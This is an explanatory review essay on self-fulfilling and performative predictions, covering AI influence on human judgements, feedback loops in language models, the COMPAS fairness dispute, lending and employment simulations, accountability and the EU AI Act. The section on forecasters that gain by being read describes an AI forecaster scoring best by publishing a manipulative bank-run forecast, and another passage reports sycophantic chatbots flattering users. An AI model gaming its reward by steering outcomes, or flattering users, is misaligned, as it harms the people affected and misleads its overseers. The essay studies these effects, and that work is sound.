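In a second task, people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overstated it by 25 points. After 30 rounds with this algorithm, people's own estimates were about 2 points higher than before, and in a longer follow-up they were about 5 points too high. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The two algorithms influenced people about equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

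The researchers also used a real product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results were white men. People who saw these pictures became more likely to pick a white man from a set of six faces as the likely financial manager, with the share rising from 32% to 38%. The share didn't rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns instead.

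The result is fairly convincing because the effect appeared in such different tasks. The main doubt is how far it applies to judgements that people care about and have time to consider. The experiments also don't show whether the bias lasts once people stop using the system.

### Do language models return users' views to them?

Language models learn from human writing and from people's ratings of the models' answers. If those answers influence what people think and write, later models will learn from opinions that earlier models helped form. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) ask in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* whether this could make a whole population confident of something false.

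In their mathematical model, a group of users tries to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user makes new observations, tells the AI what they believe, and receives a summary of what everyone believes. The users treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already contains their own opinions, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on.

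Let *λ₁* be how much the AI trusts each of *n* users and *λ₂* how much each user trusts the AI, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Each time old evidence goes from the users to the AI and back, its weight is multiplied by *nλ₁λ₂*. If this factor is below 1, the repeated evidence fades and new observations eventually lead everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the repeated evidence grows until it outweighs new observations, and everyone becomes certain of a wrong answer. With 100 users, this happens if *λ₁* and *λ₂* are both above 0.1.

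That condition may be harder to satisfy than it sounds, because people might trust an AI less when they know it is repeating a crowd, and developers can train models on things other than opinions, such as problems with checkable answers. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how strong these effects are.

They also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum. The copies repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's views. On all four topics, including whether population decline is a good thing, opinions converged near one extreme. Since another copy of the same model played the authority, the agreement could partly reflect the model's biases rather than how people would behave.

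The real-world evidence comes from 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They reasoned that if the loop exists, variety should start to fall faster whenever a version trained on newer human data replaces an older one. On their main measure, this happened at all three updates they could study.

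Other results were less consistent. Over the whole period, variety on that measure fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users individually, variety fell after updates on all six measures, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and aren't sure why the drops occurred. For example, an update might make a model better at certain tasks, so people ask it different questions without changing their opinions. The data also can't show that the newer versions had learned narrower views from their users.

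Advice can also help bring about what it describes in one person's life. Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his brother is to blame for their quarrel. It agrees that he is, so the man doesn't apologise, and the brothers stop speaking. The man may take this as proof that the chatbot was right about his brother. A 2026 experiment by Cheng and colleagues, summarised in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, found that flattering AI answers can make people less willing to repair a conflict and more trusting of the AI. That could start a credibility feedback loop, but people may also trust the AI simply because they enjoy the flattery.

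### When everyone reads the same forecast

A forecast's influence depends on how many people see it. In the earlier example of an invented road, raising the traffic forecast by 10 points reduced traffic by 6 points. If only a tenth as many drivers saw the forecast, the reduction would be about 0.6 points, which the navigation service could almost ignore.

People who rely on the same forecast also share its mistakes. Suppose 1,000 drivers choose between two equally fast roads, and each uses a separate, unreliable forecast. Their errors roughly cancel out, and about 500 take each road. If they all use one service that wrongly predicts the northern road will be faster, all 1,000 may take it. The service could avoid this by recommending different roads to different drivers, but a public forecast of an election or a share price is the same for everyone.

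On the night of the 2018 American midterm elections, the website FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts, and its live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues report that the Republicans' odds on the betting market PredictIt then rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders may have been reacting to the same vote counts, but financial experts thought the forecast was the likely cause, because little else was happening then. Anyone who checked the forecast against the betting odds might have taken the odds as independent confirmation, even though the forecast may have moved them.

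AI could make this kind of influence more common, because its forecasts are now good enough that people have reason to follow them. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. The contest measured only accuracy, but if many people ask the same model the same question and get the same answer, they may all act on it at once. The effect would be hard to measure, because no one can observe what an election result or share price would have been without the forecasts.

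People's reactions can also change abruptly. In *Formalizing questions about feedback loops from model predictions*, Jessica points out that users may stop trusting a model if an update makes its predictions clash with their expectations, even if the update also makes it more accurate. A small change to the model could then cause a large change in people's behaviour, and in that situation retraining may never settle on a stable model.

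### Forecasters that gain by being read

One reader of Gelman's post suggested that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing their forecasts. Another noted that several different forecasts could then be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example in which a newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the forecast is *p*, the chance of a run becomes

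*p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

A forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% is correct once the newspaper publishes it. The table shows what happens if the newspaper rewards its AI for low squared error.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run that follows | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI gets its best score by announcing that a bank run is certain, because the announcement makes the outcome easier to predict. This forecast slightly overstates the risk and will probably ruin the bank. Even among the honest forecasts, 10% and 90% score equally well.

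Squared error is normally a safe way to reward forecasters because it is a proper scoring rule: they can't expect to score better by reporting something other than what they believe. This guarantee assumes that the report doesn't affect the event. McCarthy stated the assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) showed that without this assumption, proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world.

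Oesterheld and colleagues proved that this problem affects every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning any rule under which misreporting lowers the expected score when the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. For each such rule, there are situations where only one forecast would be true once published, but a different forecast scores better. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly true unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

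A slightly dishonest forecast adds very little error. Suppose 30% is the honest forecast, and lowering it to 29% lowers the real chance to 29.5%. The forecast is now half a point too low, which adds only 0.000025 to the expected squared error. But an event with a 29.5% chance is slightly easier to predict than one with a 30% chance, which reduces the expected squared error by about 0.002. The forecaster therefore has a lower expected error by reporting 29% instead of 30%.

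The more strongly people react to a forecast, the further the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth. For a yes-or-no event scored by squared error, the gap is at most half the slope of the response. If a 10-point change in the forecast moves the real chance by 2 points, the slope is 0.2 and the best-scoring forecast can be off by at most 10 points. A forecaster with more readers can therefore gain more from a false forecast. In simulations with invented responses, Oesterheld and colleagues found that errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

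For yes-or-no events, some scoring rules can make the error as small as desired, but they would be impractical because the rewards would have to vary enormously. An expert might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds but only a few cents near one half. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

The incentive arises only if the forecaster considers the effect of publishing when it chooses its forecast, or if its developers select whichever forecasts scored best after publication. Ordinary retraining doesn't create this incentive, and if it settles on a forecast, that forecast is true once published. Prediction markets work in a similar way if each trader is too small to influence the overall forecast.

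But these methods don't choose between true forecasts according to their consequences. If the newspaper started with a forecast of 50% and repeatedly corrected it to match the resulting chance of a run, it would end up at 10%. If it started at 70%, it would end up at 90%.

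## What does this add to the usual account of algorithmic bias?

Research on algorithmic bias mostly compares how well a tool predicts outcomes for different groups. A tool can do well on some of these comparisons even if its use caused the difference in outcomes between the groups. Ordinary causal inference, the study of what an action changes, can deal with much of this problem. It works less well when engineers keep retraining a model, when a firm gains by making people more predictable, or when a decision about one person affects others.

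### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known argument about algorithmic bias concerns COMPAS, the tool in the Loomis case. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, compared the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they faced new charges within two years. COMPAS was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. It wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals almost twice as often as white defendants. Among defendants who went on to reoffend, it gave low scores to white defendants more often than to Black defendants.

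Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same thing for Black and white defendants, because similar shares of high scorers in each group reoffended. This property is called equal predictive value.

Both sides could be right, as an invented example shows. Two groups have 100 people each, and in both groups 60% of people labelled high-risk reoffend, as do 20% of those labelled low-risk.

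| | Group with more reoffending | Group with less reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 75 people, 45 reoffend | 50 people, 30 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 25 people, 5 reoffend | 50 people, 10 reoffend |
| Overall reoffending (the base rate) | 50% | 40% |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 30 of 50 (60%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| Reoffenders with a low-risk label | 5 of 50 (10%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

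The labels mean the same thing in both groups, but the error rates differ in much the same way ProPublica found. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, proved that if base rates differ, a tool that makes any mistakes can't have equal predictive values and also equal false positive and false negative rates across groups.

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute took the base rates as given, and so did the proofs that led many researchers to conclude that people have to choose between definitions of fairness. ProPublica counted new charges over two years because the makers of COMPAS had used the same benchmark. Neither side asked whether the scores had affected those charges, although Broward County's courts used the scores in setting bail. After the county adopted COMPAS, judges there became more likely to confine people with high scores, and detention before trial seems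 to increase later offending. The scores may therefore have slightly widened the difference in base rates, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### A tool that creates the gap it predicts

Suppose that the people in groups A and B are alike. In both groups, 20% would reoffend on probation and 40% would reoffend after prison. A tool gives everyone in A a risk of 40% and everyone in B a risk of 20%, perhaps because it learned from a time when judges imprisoned more people from A. Judges now imprison everyone in A and put everyone in B on probation. As predicted, 40% of A and 20% of B reoffend. (These numbers are invented.)

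The tool is calibrated in each group, but its use caused the whole gap in their reoffending rates. If judges had put everyone on probation, both groups would have reoffended at 20%.

ProPublica's test would at least detect a problem. If a score of 40% counts as high risk, everyone in A who doesn't reoffend has been wrongly flagged, and nobody in B has. The developer could answer that unequal error rates are unavoidable because base rates differ. This is mathematically correct, but the base rates differ only because judges use the tool. If everyone were on probation, a tool that gave everyone a risk of 20% would be calibrated and have equal error rates, so the two definitions of fairness wouldn't conflict.

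Real effects are probably much smaller than in the example, because judges often ignore scores and prison after conviction seems to have little effect on reoffending on average. The example shows what calibration can't rule out, but it doesn't estimate what happened in Broward County.

### Fairness rules that stop holding

A tool built to satisfy a fairness rule may also break that rule once people use it. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (Mishler and Dalmasso, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which a tool uses only income to predict which loan applicants will become homeowners. Low-income applicants have a 45% chance of buying a home, so the tool predicts that they won't, and it is right 55% of the time in both of the groups it covers.

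Suppose lenders then use the predictions to help the poorer group, approving 90% of its low-income applicants instead of 30%. By the example's formulas, 76% of these applicants become homeowners, so the tool's negative predictions are right only 24% of the time in this group. In the other group, they are still right 55% of the time. The tool no longer has equal predictive value for the two groups because lenders used it to help the poorer one.

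Mishler and Dalmasso prove that a rule of this kind will fail if deployment changes the relevant rates by different amounts in the two groups. Some later papers overstate this result as proof that such rules must always fail.

They propose judging predictions against what would happen under one fixed decision, such as whether each applicant would become a homeowner without a loan. Using the tool changes who gets a loan, but not the answer to that question. The same test would reveal the tool's error in the prison example, because A's risk on probation is 20%, not 40%.

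### The delayed impact of equal lending

A rule that a bank must lend to equal shares of two groups covers only who gets loans, so the bank can comply whatever happens to borrowers afterwards. But complying can still harm the group the rule is meant to protect. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) studied how such rules affect borrowers' later credit scores.

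In their simulation, a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default. If the chance of repayment is *ρ*, the expected change is 75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*), which is positive when *ρ* is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan, the bank breaks even when *ρ* is 80%. A bank that cares only about profit therefore makes loans that raise its borrowers' scores on average.

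Now suppose the bank must lend to the same share of Black and white applicants. Cutting its loans to the larger white group would be expensive, so it meets the requirement mostly by lending to more Black applicants, including some whose chance of repayment is below two-thirds. If ten people with a 60% chance borrow, six repay and gain 75 points each, while four default and lose 150 each, so their average score falls by 15 points.

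Liu and colleagues ran the simulation on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned from a repaid loan, equal lending rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. When the ratio was ten to one, the bank was so cautious that the same rule did not lower the average. Equalizing lending rates only among people who would repay did not lower it in either case. But Liu and colleagues also proved that in some settings this second rule does harm and equal lending rates help, so neither rule is always safer.

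The scores were real, but the gains and losses were assumed. The model covers only one round of lending, and being refused a loan has no effect on a person's score in it. Fairness rules are more likely to help if the bank underestimates how many people in the disadvantaged group would repay, because it would otherwise lend them too little. The result is therefore a reason to check what a rule does in a particular market, not a general argument against equal lending.

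### Who gets a job?

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, call for "prospective fairness", which means forecasting how a policy would change the distribution of things people need, such as jobs. They tested the idea on Swiss records from 2003, in which 43.6% of unemployed women and 39.7% of unemployed men became long-term unemployed.

The simulated agency gives training places first to the people with the highest predicted risk of long-term unemployment, much as Flanders uses predicted risk to decide whom to contact first. Each person gets the available programme that should help them most. In one version of the simulation, the risk scores are ordinary predictions. In another, they approximately satisfy "equal opportunity", which here means that among people who will become long-term unemployed, the tool correctly identifies the same share of women as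 of men.

| Policy | Women | Men | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 43.6% | 39.7% | 3.9 |
| Ordinary scores | 40.4% | 37.2% | 3.2 |
| Equal-opportunity scores | 40.9% | 36.8% | 4.1 |
| Ordinary scores, five times the places | 35.1% | 34.2% | 0.9 |
| Equal-opportunity scores, five times the places | 36.2% | 33.2% | 3.0 |

The ordinary scores fail the usual fairness tests because they label more women than men as high risk and wrongly flag more women. But women were at higher risk, and under this policy a high score brings help. The fairness rule makes women's scores more like men's, so women get fewer of the best places.

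Whether a high score gets someone help depends on the policy. Austria's employment service planned to focus on people with middling prospects, reasoning that training would do little for those at the highest risk. In the simulation, withholding help from the highest-risk group did not lower overall long-term unemployment. The rate was 38.6%, the same as under the Flemish policy, and the gap between women and men was slightly larger.

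The forecasts come from a simple calculation. For each group, add up over every type of person and every decision:

(past outcome rate for that type under that decision) × (share of the group that is of that type) × (how often the new policy gives that type that decision).

The first two numbers come from old records and the third from the proposed policy. This works only if the records include everything that influenced both caseworkers' decisions and people's chances of finding work. It also assumes that programmes will work as well as before, and that the policy won't change who becomes unemployed later. Zezulka and Genin say the last assumption is strictly false but hope the error is small. So their method covers the effect of predictions on outcomes, but not the feedback loop. They also don't allow for uncertainty in the estimated effects of training, so the difference between gaps of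 3.9 and 4.1 points may mean nothing, though the difference between 0.9 and 3.0 is more persuasive.

A good prediction sometimes has no effect. In an interview titled *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice* (Hendrix, 2026), the information scientist Ben Green describes helping to build a model for Memphis that predicted which properties needed investment, but the city didn't have the money to act on its predictions. Green argues that people should judge algorithms mainly by their real-world effects, and less by accuracy or fairness scores.

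### Is this just causal inference?

In *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions*, Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen (2025) complain that fairness researchers have paid much attention to bias and discrimination but little to the ethics of performative prediction. The complaint seems fair about the ethics but less so about the mathematics. Lum and Isaac simulated feedback in policing in 2016, Liu and colleagues published their work on lending in 2018, and Zezulka and Genin review a growing literature on "long-term fairness". Part of the apparent neglect may be because researchers study the same effects under other names.

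One objection is that "performative prediction" may be only a new name for an old problem. The mistake in the prison example is to compare A's outcomes after prison with B's outcomes on probation, and statisticians have warned against this kind of comparison for decades.

Researchers have already studied part of this problem under the name "selective labels", a term that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017. A label is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict, and it is selective when a decision determines whether anyone sees that outcome. The problem exists even when no algorithm is involved. If a judge refuses bail, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, nobody learns what the defendant would have done if released.

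Suppose a court releases 60 of 100 defendants and 12 of them miss their court date. If it had released all 100, between 12 and 52 would have missed theirs. Without further assumptions, the records can't narrow this range. They also can't narrow the range for group A, since they contain nobody from A on probation.

When cases are assigned to judges at random, as in the research on prison and reoffending, researchers can use the outcomes of people released by lenient judges to estimate what would have happened to similar people detained by strict ones. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes several methods of this kind. Another approach is to assume that if judges consistently refuse bail in a certain kind of case, those defendants would have done badly if released. But that assumes the judges are right, which is often the point in dispute.

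Researchers haven't solved the problem of missing outcomes, even if it is an old one. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling them in depends on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible answers when judges may have seen information that the records leave out.

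In *Interventions over Predictions*, Barabas, Virza and colleagues (2017) argued that courts and researchers should ask which interventions reduce crime, instead of predicting who will commit it.

*Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes* (Zezulka and Genin, 2025) gives the fullest version of the objection, arguing that the fault lies in standard forecasts, not in their influence. One of its examples comes from a study of pneumonia patients in Pittsburgh. A model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. If doctors had used the scores to decide whom to admit, they might have sent these patients home, and more of them would have died.

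The low-risk forecast was accurate for patients treated as usual, but a doctor could easily read it as "low risk whatever you do". Similarly, a caseworker might read "high risk of unemployment" as a reason to help someone or as a sign that help would be wasted. Zezulka and Genin recommend conditional predictions, which forecast the outcome under each available decision. For a patient with asthma, such a prediction would show low risk in intensive care but high risk at home.

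This is convincing for the pneumonia and prison examples, but it assumes that announcing a conditional prediction doesn't change how well each decision works. Zezulka and Genin acknowledge that a doctor might become complacent after reading that a patient should do well in hospital, or that a patient might overhear a bad forecast and respond less well to treatment. They think such effects are usually small if the person who reads the forecast isn't the one who provides the treatment. But the teachers who read the list at Oak School also taught the children, and voters who read an election forecast also decide whether to vote, so in both cases the forecast is part of the treatment.

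### What the standard methods leave out

Retraining can destroy the evidence needed for causal inference. Suppose judges used to imprison 75% of group A and 25% of group B. With the same effects as before, 35% of A and 25% of B reoffended. A researcher could compare prison with probation within each group and find that prison adds 20 points. But the developer trains an ordinary model on group averages, and judges imprison anyone with a predicted risk above 30%. They now imprison everyone in A and nobody in B, so the new data don't allow that comparison. The gap in reoffending grows from 10 points to 20, and the next model predicts 40% for A and 20% for B.

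After that, the tool is stable, meaning that retraining no longer changes its scores. No one in A is on probation any longer to compare with those in prison. The tool would also be stable if it scored both groups at 20%, both at 40%, or A at 20% and B at 40%. Which stable point it reaches depends on the old records and the cutoff. A study of a single decision can estimate the effect of prison, but it doesn't explain why the court ended up with one arrangement rather than another.

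The second difference is the developer's incentive to steer people toward the outcomes it predicts, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe as unique to performative prediction. The invented payday lender's error fell to zero once its forecasts made everyone default, so a developer paid for accuracy would prefer that outcome. Causal inference can measure the harm, but explaining why a developer might choose it requires analysing the developer's interests.

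Finally, a decision about one person may affect other people. The usual methods assume that it doesn't, and Mishler and Dalmasso state this assumption explicitly. But suppose 20 people are looking for work and there are only 10 vacancies. If an agency trains 10 of them, they may get all the jobs, and training will seem to work perfectly. If it trains all 20, still only 10 can get jobs. Forecasts based on the first result would be badly wrong about the second, even if they were correct for each person when the agency trained only 10. The simplest form of causal inference leaves out such effects, but economists have methods for studying them.

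### Bias and influence can occur separately

A tool can be biased without influencing anything. The algorithm in the Oakland study singled out Black residents for extra policing, but no officers acted on its forecasts. Similarly, a program that reads handwritten postcodes might make more mistakes with left-handed people's writing.

A prediction can also do harm without favouring any group. The hypothetical mortgage lender's borrowers were all alike, yet its forecasts caused half of their defaults. In the pneumonia example, the model's scores were misleading because hospitals had given patients with asthma good care, not because anyone had treated them unfairly.

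Now suppose the tool in the prison example gives both groups a risk of 40%, and judges imprison everyone. In each group, 20 more people in every hundred reoffend than would have on probation. But the tool is calibrated, its error rates are equal across the groups, and both groups reoffend at the same rate, so it would look fair in any comparison between them, including one of their outcomes after judges began using it.

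## Who is accountable when a prediction helps to cause its outcome?

Often nobody is accountable, because developers can say they only made a forecast and users can say they only relied on it. Some philosophers argue that both have a duty to understand how a tool affects the outcome it predicts. EU law covers some feedback loops, but most of the relevant duties don't apply until December 2027. Even then, the law won't expressly require anyone to measure a tool's effect on the outcome it predicts.

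### Process mistakes

In *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens trace the problem to a "process mistake", which is treating something as fixed when your own activity influences it. A credit agency estimates a borrower's risk as if it were a fixed fact, and a lender plans around the agency's score in the same way. But the lender uses the score to set the interest rate, which affects whether the borrower repays.

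Suppose a high interest rate helps to cause a default, and someone asks the credit-scoring agency and the lender to account for it. The agency replies that its job is to estimate risk, not to influence it, and the lender that it charged more because it expected a default. Both may be sincere. Accountability would be just as hard to assign if one person made every forecast and one other person used them all, so the difficulty isn't only that many people each contributed a little.

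Companies can make process mistakes more likely by keeping forecasters apart from the people who use their forecasts. King and Mertens quote a *Harvard Business Review* article that recommends this separation. Its example is an industrial company whose analysts forecast how many staff would be available at dozens of sites. Managers saw only a simple display of the staff they would need and the actions to take. If managers responded to a forecast shortage by ordering overtime, and exhausted staff then called in sick, the analysts would see the rise in absences they had predicted but might never learn about the overtime.

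Some self-fulfilling predictions don't involve a process mistake. Doctors who withdraw life support after a poor prognosis know that the patient will die as a result, so it is reasonable to ask them to justify the decision. People can also exploit the mistake in others. For example, a police officer who wanted a crime forecast to come true could order extra-vigilant patrols in the predicted places. This works only while others take the forecast at face value. If everyone involved knew that the outcome depended on their acting on the forecast, it would be a plan rather than a prediction.

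King and Mertens compare process mistakes to implicit bias. People may not be fully to blame for effects they don't notice, but they can learn to look for them. King and Mertens suggest that forecasters and users work together more closely, and that someone keep track of the whole system.

Ignorance also becomes a weaker excuse as evidence accumulates. Experiments have shown that interest rates affect default, so a lender can't reasonably claim ignorance. A judge has a better excuse, because most of the stronger studies find that prison after conviction has little effect on reoffending on average.

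### Three police captains

A thought experiment by King and Mertens shows why these mistakes can be hard to notice. A city's data scientists send police captains daily predictions of where crime will be highest, but a software bug that nobody knows about makes the predictions random. Captain Deployment sends extra officers to the predicted hot spots. Captain Rotation sends the usual number but changes which officers go, to share the hard work. Captain Avoidance keeps officers away from the hot spots to reduce stress.

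Suppose police normally record 10 crimes a day for every 100 blocks. Extra patrols raise this to 15, and reduced patrols lower it to 5. (These numbers are invented.) After a month, the captains see the following:

| Captain | Crimes per 100 predicted hot spots | Crimes per 100 other blocks | Likely conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment | 15 | 10 | The predictions work |
| Rotation | 10 | 10 | The predictions are useless |
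| Avoidance | 5 | 10 | The predictions are wrong |

All three captains received equally bad predictions, but only Captain Deployment has no reason to complain. King and Mertens call this an error without an error signal. Captain Deployment may trust the predictions more next month, which creates a credibility feedback loop. If the data scientists train their model on her records, they create an outcome feedback loop. In both cases, people treat results they influenced as independent evidence.

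When a prediction helps to cause its outcome, the outcome can reinforce any reason for trusting the prediction, however bad. If Captain Deployment believed the forecasts because they matched her prejudice about a neighbourhood, the crime figures would seem to support the prejudice.

King and Mertens think that people who use self-defeating predictions are better off, because the failures prompt them to look for a mistake. But they may blame the predictions when their own response caused the failure. Suppose the data scientists fix the bug, so that the predicted hot spots do have 50% more crime than other blocks. Captain Avoidance halves the number of crimes that police record there, from 15 to 7.5, and still sees less crime than elsewhere. She would reject accurate predictions for the same reason that she rejected random ones. Captain Deployment would see the predictions succeed with or without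 the bug. Only Captain Rotation would find out whether they were accurate, because the way she uses them doesn't change how much crime police record.

An organisation that carefully compares its predictions with outcomes may therefore become more confident in a bad system. King and Mertens think this is a particular problem for machine learning, which can find patterns that predict well without anyone knowing why. The model's accuracy may then be the only evidence that it works.

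They acknowledge that a controlled trial could reveal the problem, but say that people often need predictions before anyone can run a trial. That is sometimes true, but it doesn't excuse every failure to run one. Courts in Dane County and child welfare teams in Douglas County randomised who saw the scores while carrying on with their ordinary work.

### Explaining what a tool does to people

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen argue that the developers and users of a risk assessment tool have a duty to find out how it affects the people it scores. They call their standard explainability-in-context.

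Ordinary explainability covers how a tool works, such as which facts it uses and how much weight it gives them. Critics of COMPAS have demanded this information because defendants can't easily challenge a score when the company treats the tool's workings as a trade secret. Explainability-in-context also covers where the training data came from, how scores influence judges, and how the resulting sentences affect reoffending.

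A tool can be easy to explain in the ordinary sense but fail this wider test. For example, a tool might add two points if the defendant is under 23 and one point for each previous conviction. Any defendant could work out why he got a high score, but he couldn't tell whether young people in the old records had reoffended because of their age or because judges had sent them to prison.

Khosrowi and van Basshuysen therefore want tools to make at least two forecasts for each defendant, one for prison and one for another sentence, such as probation. Suppose one defendant has a 40% risk of reoffending whatever the sentence, while another has a 20% risk on probation and a 40% risk after prison. If past judges had imprisoned most people like the second defendant, an ordinary tool could give both of them a risk of about 40%. Two forecasts would show the judge that prison is likely to make the second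 defendant more dangerous. (Estimating such forecasts reliably is a separate problem.)

The duties fall on different people:

- Developers should provide these conditional predictions, work on better methods for making them, and answer for harm that results if they don't.
- Judges should consider how each sentence might affect the defendant's rehabilitation and risk of reoffending, instead of treating the risk as fixed.

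Defendants and their lawyers could also use the forecasts to argue that a high score is likely to fulfil itself by leading to a harsh sentence, and that relying on it would violate due process. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen conclude that developers and users are currently violating their duties. In a later article with Ahlers, they write that performative prediction also creates new responsibilities for regulators and policymakers.

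### Is the standard too demanding?

One objection is that some of these effects are good. A low score might keep someone out of prison and so help him stay out of trouble. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen reply that they don't want to remove every effect, but that people need to know about the effects, good and bad, before deciding what to do about them.

But this reply conflicts with other parts of their article, where they say that only causes independent of the prediction should influence a risk score. Under that rule, the second defendant above would score 20%, and the judge would not learn that prison might double the risk. Showing both forecasts is more useful than trying to remove the effect of prison from a single score.

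Another objection is that the standard would cost so much to meet that companies would stop making risk assessment tools, and courts would lose the benefits of using them. Khosrowi and van Basshuysen answer that they aren't asking for a moratorium, and that courts could keep using the tools while developers work towards the standard.

They also point out that getting rid of the tools wouldn't get rid of the problem, since a judge's hunch can be self-fulfilling too. Researchers can test a tool on thousands of cases but have much less to study with a hunch, which is a good reason to prefer a well-studied tool. It is a weaker defence of current tools, since Khosrowi and van Basshuysen say they know of none that makes forecasts for different sentences.

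Under their proposal, defendants could challenge a decision if nobody can rule out that the score will help to cause the outcome it predicts. This part seems the hardest to apply, because hardly any developer could rule that out. Detecting a small effect would take an enormous trial, and no trial can show how prison would affect a particular person. Applied strictly, the rule would allow a challenge to almost every score and could amount to the moratorium they say they don't want. It would be more practical to require developers to publish an estimate of the effect with its uncertainty.

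Developers also couldn't meet the standard alone. They would need courts to record each sentence and what happened afterwards, and courts would need help to interpret the results. If the duty applied only to developers, courts would have another reason to say that someone else was responsible for the tool's effects.

### When a score counts as a decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that estimates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains that the court treated this scoring as profiling under data protection law and held that the agency itself makes an automated decision, not just a forecast, when a lender draws strongly on its score.

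So a credit agency can't avoid these rules just because a bank signs the contract. But the ruling concerns who makes a loan decision, and it doesn't require SCHUFA or the bank to find out whether low scores lead to worse terms, or whether worse terms lead to default.

### The EU's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act, a law adopted in 2024, explicitly mentions feedback loops in its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many tools used in schools, hiring, policing and courts. If such a system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires its developers to remove the risk that biased outputs will affect the data it uses later, or reduce that risk "as far as possible". They must also take appropriate measures against any feedback loops that remain.

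Suppose a system scores job applicants and learns from the careers of those a company hires. If it underrates women, the company hires fewer of them, and the system gets little data that could correct the error. The rule would require the developer to address this feedback loop.

However, a tool that doesn't learn after release can still help to cause the outcomes it predicts. It is also unclear whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer trains a new version each year, as Wisconsin did with its dropout warnings. Article 10, which Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems* reproduces, partly fills this gap because it applies whether or not a system learns after release. It requires developers to examine their training data for harmful biases, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

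Both rules are about bias, so they may not cover harm that affects everyone equally, such as the defaults that the invented mortgage lender's forecasts caused. Even if a regulator interpreted "biased" to mean systematically wrong, the lender's forecasts wouldn't qualify, because they were accurate at its stable point.

The feedback-loop rule also doesn't cover credibility feedback loops, because they don't change a system's data. Article 14 comes closer, because it requires developers to help the people overseeing a system stay aware that they may rely on it too much, and to let them override it. This would probably not help Captain Deployment, who has no reason to override predictions that keep coming true.

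### Must developers measure the effect?

For high-risk systems, the Act does not expressly require developers to compare outcomes with and without the tool. Developers must declare how accurate the tool is, but a self-fulfilling prediction can look more accurate than it would if it had not influenced the outcome. They must also test the tool before release, when it can't yet have influenced anyone.

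The best argument for a duty to measure comes from Article 9, on risk management. Developers must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from using the tool as intended, and must update this analysis with data collected after release. It seems foreseeable that a score could lead to a harmful prison sentence. But Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or by giving users adequate technical information. A developer could argue that sentencing is the judge's responsibility, which is the excuse King and Mertens describe. One could reply that adding a forecast for each possible sentence would be a change in design and would give judges useful information.

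In practice, the feedback-loop rule might also require some measurement, because a developer would find it hard to show that it had reduced a loop "as far as possible" without estimating the loop's size. But the Act doesn't specify how to make that estimate, and leaves the Commission to encourage methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions, which they say had received little attention.

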